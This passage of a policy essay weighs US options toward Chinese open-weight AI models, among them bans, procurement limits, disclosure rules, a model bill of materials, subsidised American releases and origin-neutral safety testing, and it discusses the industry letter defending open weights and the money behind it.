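A US ban would also face legal challenges. A 2019 executive order addresses the risk that foreign adversaries will exploit weaknesses in American information technology. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the order a poor basis for restricting Anthropic because it targets imports, so it would fit Chinese models better. But the sanctions law behind such measures protects "informational materials", and model weights might qualify. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count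 as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, whatever their origin. A government could enforce this for a foreign model by barring hosts from offering it until it passes. People could still run private copies, as they could under a ban, but the developer would have a reason to fix the model.

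### Limits on what the government buys

Procurement limits affect fewer people than a ban. In June 2025, Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill to keep Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean models out of federal agencies. According to ThePrint, a federal council would keep a list of these models. The bill would allow exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek. The House committees now want to extend such limits to contractors, with a narrow waiver process.

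Governments have good reasons to be stricter about their own systems than about everyone else's. They handle secrets, and they can choose suppliers without restricting anyone's right to publish. The bill's bipartisan sponsorship also makes the idea more likely to survive the change of control in Congress.

Derivatives make it hard to decide which models a list of foreign models should cover. Composer 2 came from an American company but started as a Moonshot model, so a rule that covered only models published under a Chinese name would miss it. Extending the rule to every descendant would require reliable records of each model's ancestry, and would also restrict a model that an American company had retrained to remove the flaws. It would be more sensible to let an agency use a derivative that had itself passed the relevant tests.

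The government has already had trouble following this kind of policy. In September 2026, Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### Telling customers which model they are using

The White House science office and the Treasury have discussed making American companies disclose on their websites whether they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan as a way to discourage use of the models without a new restriction that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb said that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that the Chinese models it uses run only through approved American providers.

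A notice that a product contains Qwen would do little for a traveller asking Airbnb for a refund, because it would leave out the model's version, Airbnb's changes to it and the filters around it. The traveller could learn only the model's country of origin, which could embarrass Airbnb but isn't enough information to judge the risk.

The committees' "AI bill of materials" could be more useful. It would list the models inside a product and where they came from. If it also included each model's exact version and file fingerprints, a bank could find out within minutes whether a newly discovered flaw affected its software. For this purpose, the list would have to cover models from every country, since American models have flaws too.

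Keeping these records would be a real burden for companies. A firm like DoorDash, with 25 Chinese model families and presumably many others, would need to track all of them. But a company that can't list the models it runs will struggle to fix them. Even a good list wouldn't cover private users or companies that lied about a derivative's origin. Outsiders can sometimes catch such companies, as shown by the developer who identified the model behind Composer 2.

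### Offering developers something better

Restrictions on Chinese models do less harm if users have alternatives. American companies already publish open-weight models, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron, but the committees found none that matched the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

The leading American laboratories want to cooperate against theft and distillation, but competition law makes cooperation between rivals risky, so they have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, or protection from liability. In October 2026, Gupta, Fuller and Speer proposed in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that a laboratory using this protection should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed independent risk evaluations.

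The schedule of regular releases is meant to help firms plan products built on open-weight models. American companies now publish these models when they choose, so a firm can't know whether the one it uses will have a successor. Because many hosts could offer the same weights, competition would also push prices towards the cost of computing.

The independent evaluation could make this a safety measure, but the schedule could undermine it. A laboratory that needed to publish by June to keep its antitrust protection would want a quick pass, and officials eager to compete with China might want the same. To prevent this, the law should let a laboratory keep its protection if it withholds a model that has failed. But then a laboratory that didn't want to publish might not mind failing, so evaluators would also have to check whether it had seriously tried to fix the model. The laboratories would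 bear most of the cost, since a free model can take customers from a paid one. Those that didn't want the protection could ignore the scheme.

Hedlin would use public money instead. His main idea is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. The government would set performance and safety criteria for open-weight models and pay American developers only when they delivered models that met them. It would take no shares in the companies. Developers could use the promise to raise money from investors, who are reluctant to fund a product that anyone can download for free.

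Hedlin puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be four times the cost of the programme to remove Huawei's equipment. He also wants agencies to favour secure American open-weight models where they need to customise or host a model themselves. He suggests that the leading laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to train on answers from the laboratories' models.

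His argument about diplomacy is more original. If only China publishes leading open-weight models, an American proposal to limit them looks like an attempt to hold back a competitor. If both countries publish them, both would give something up by accepting limits, which makes it easier to agree on mutual standards. This is plausible, and American models would also give the two countries' testing institutes something to compare. But if the American government spends billions on its own open-weight industry, it may become less willing to restrict it.

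Neither proposal would remove existing models. If a new American model were as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro and much harder to misuse, honest firms might switch to it, but attackers would stay with Kimi. If the new model were more capable, its safeguards would have to survive retraining, or attackers would gain a better tool. Any payment or antitrust protection should therefore depend on how the model performs after hostile fine-tuning.

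Congress has taken a more modest step. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Publicity could help buyers if it included test results, and would help them more if the government tested American models in the same way. The bill's prospects looked poor in mid-September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

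### The industry letter and the money behind the argument

Twenty-five organisations published a letter defending open weights on July 24, 2026, a few days after reports that the administration might ban Chinese models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the original signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. The number of signatories later passed 250.

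The signatories make the familiar arguments about cost, competition, independence and defence, and admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid premature restrictions. They want targeted measures against unlawful copying through distillation, because developers also use the technique legitimately to improve models.

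The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", a standard that deserves more criticism than it has received. It is reasonable for a hosted model, which its owner can correct after the first accident, but a government that waits for a demonstrated harm from an open-weight model will act after the model can no longer be withdrawn. The review before release that MacCarthy wants would catch at least some problems in time.

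The signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models. Fireworks AI and Together AI earn money by hosting open-weight models for others. The full list of signatories, in Microsoft's version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes DoorDash and SpaceX. The House committees investigated three companies, including DoorDash and Anysphere, which SpaceX bought.

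Closed laboratories have the opposite interest. Two days before the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that such companies stand to benefit if open models face more scrutiny. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who call this regulatory capture, meaning that large companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, bases his safety argument on the developer's loss of control after release, and he is right about that loss even if his company benefits from the argument.

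The two camps overlap more than this suggests. OpenAI, which sells closed models and publishes some open ones, signed the letter the day after it appeared. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* reports that Anthropic didn't sign but also opposed a ban on open weights. It asked instead for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model before release. Chip controls and action against distillation would mainly burden Anthropic's competitors, but the testing would apply to Anthropic too. (Foundation Capital invests in start-ups, so it has its own reasons to like open models.)

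### Safer models or different models

The table compares the responses by what they could change.

| Response | Acts on | Cannot reach | Who pays | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order against a hosted model | The company's servers | Published weights | The company and its customers | Can force improvements |
| Chip controls and Entity List | The developer's next model | Models already published | Chip makers and the developer | None directly, but may give defenders time |
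| Ban by country | Domestic firms and hosts | Private copies and attackers abroad | Start-ups and researchers | None |
| Procurement limit by country | Agencies and contractors | Private buyers | Contractors and taxpayers | None, though government systems may be safer |
| Bill of materials | What buyers know | Private use and hidden derivatives | Companies that keep the records | Helps corrections reach users |
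| Scheduled American releases | Laboratories that want antitrust protection | Existing foreign models | The laboratories | Depends on the evaluation |
| Advance purchase | Developers who want the payment | Existing foreign models | Taxpayers | Depends on the safety criteria |
| Testing for models from any country | Developers and hosts that want access to the market | Private copies | Developers and testers | Rewards improvement |

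Measures based on nationality mostly change whose model people use. They can be justified for other reasons, such as keeping foreign software out of military systems or reducing dependence on a rival, but a government should state those reasons and not present the measures as AI safety. Measures based on tests can improve safeguards because the developer can act on the results.

Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under a ban on Chinese models, this would have gained the company nothing in the American market. If access to American cloud hosts had instead depended on meeting a published limit on hacking ability, Moonshot would have had a commercial reason to filter much more, and so would American developers.
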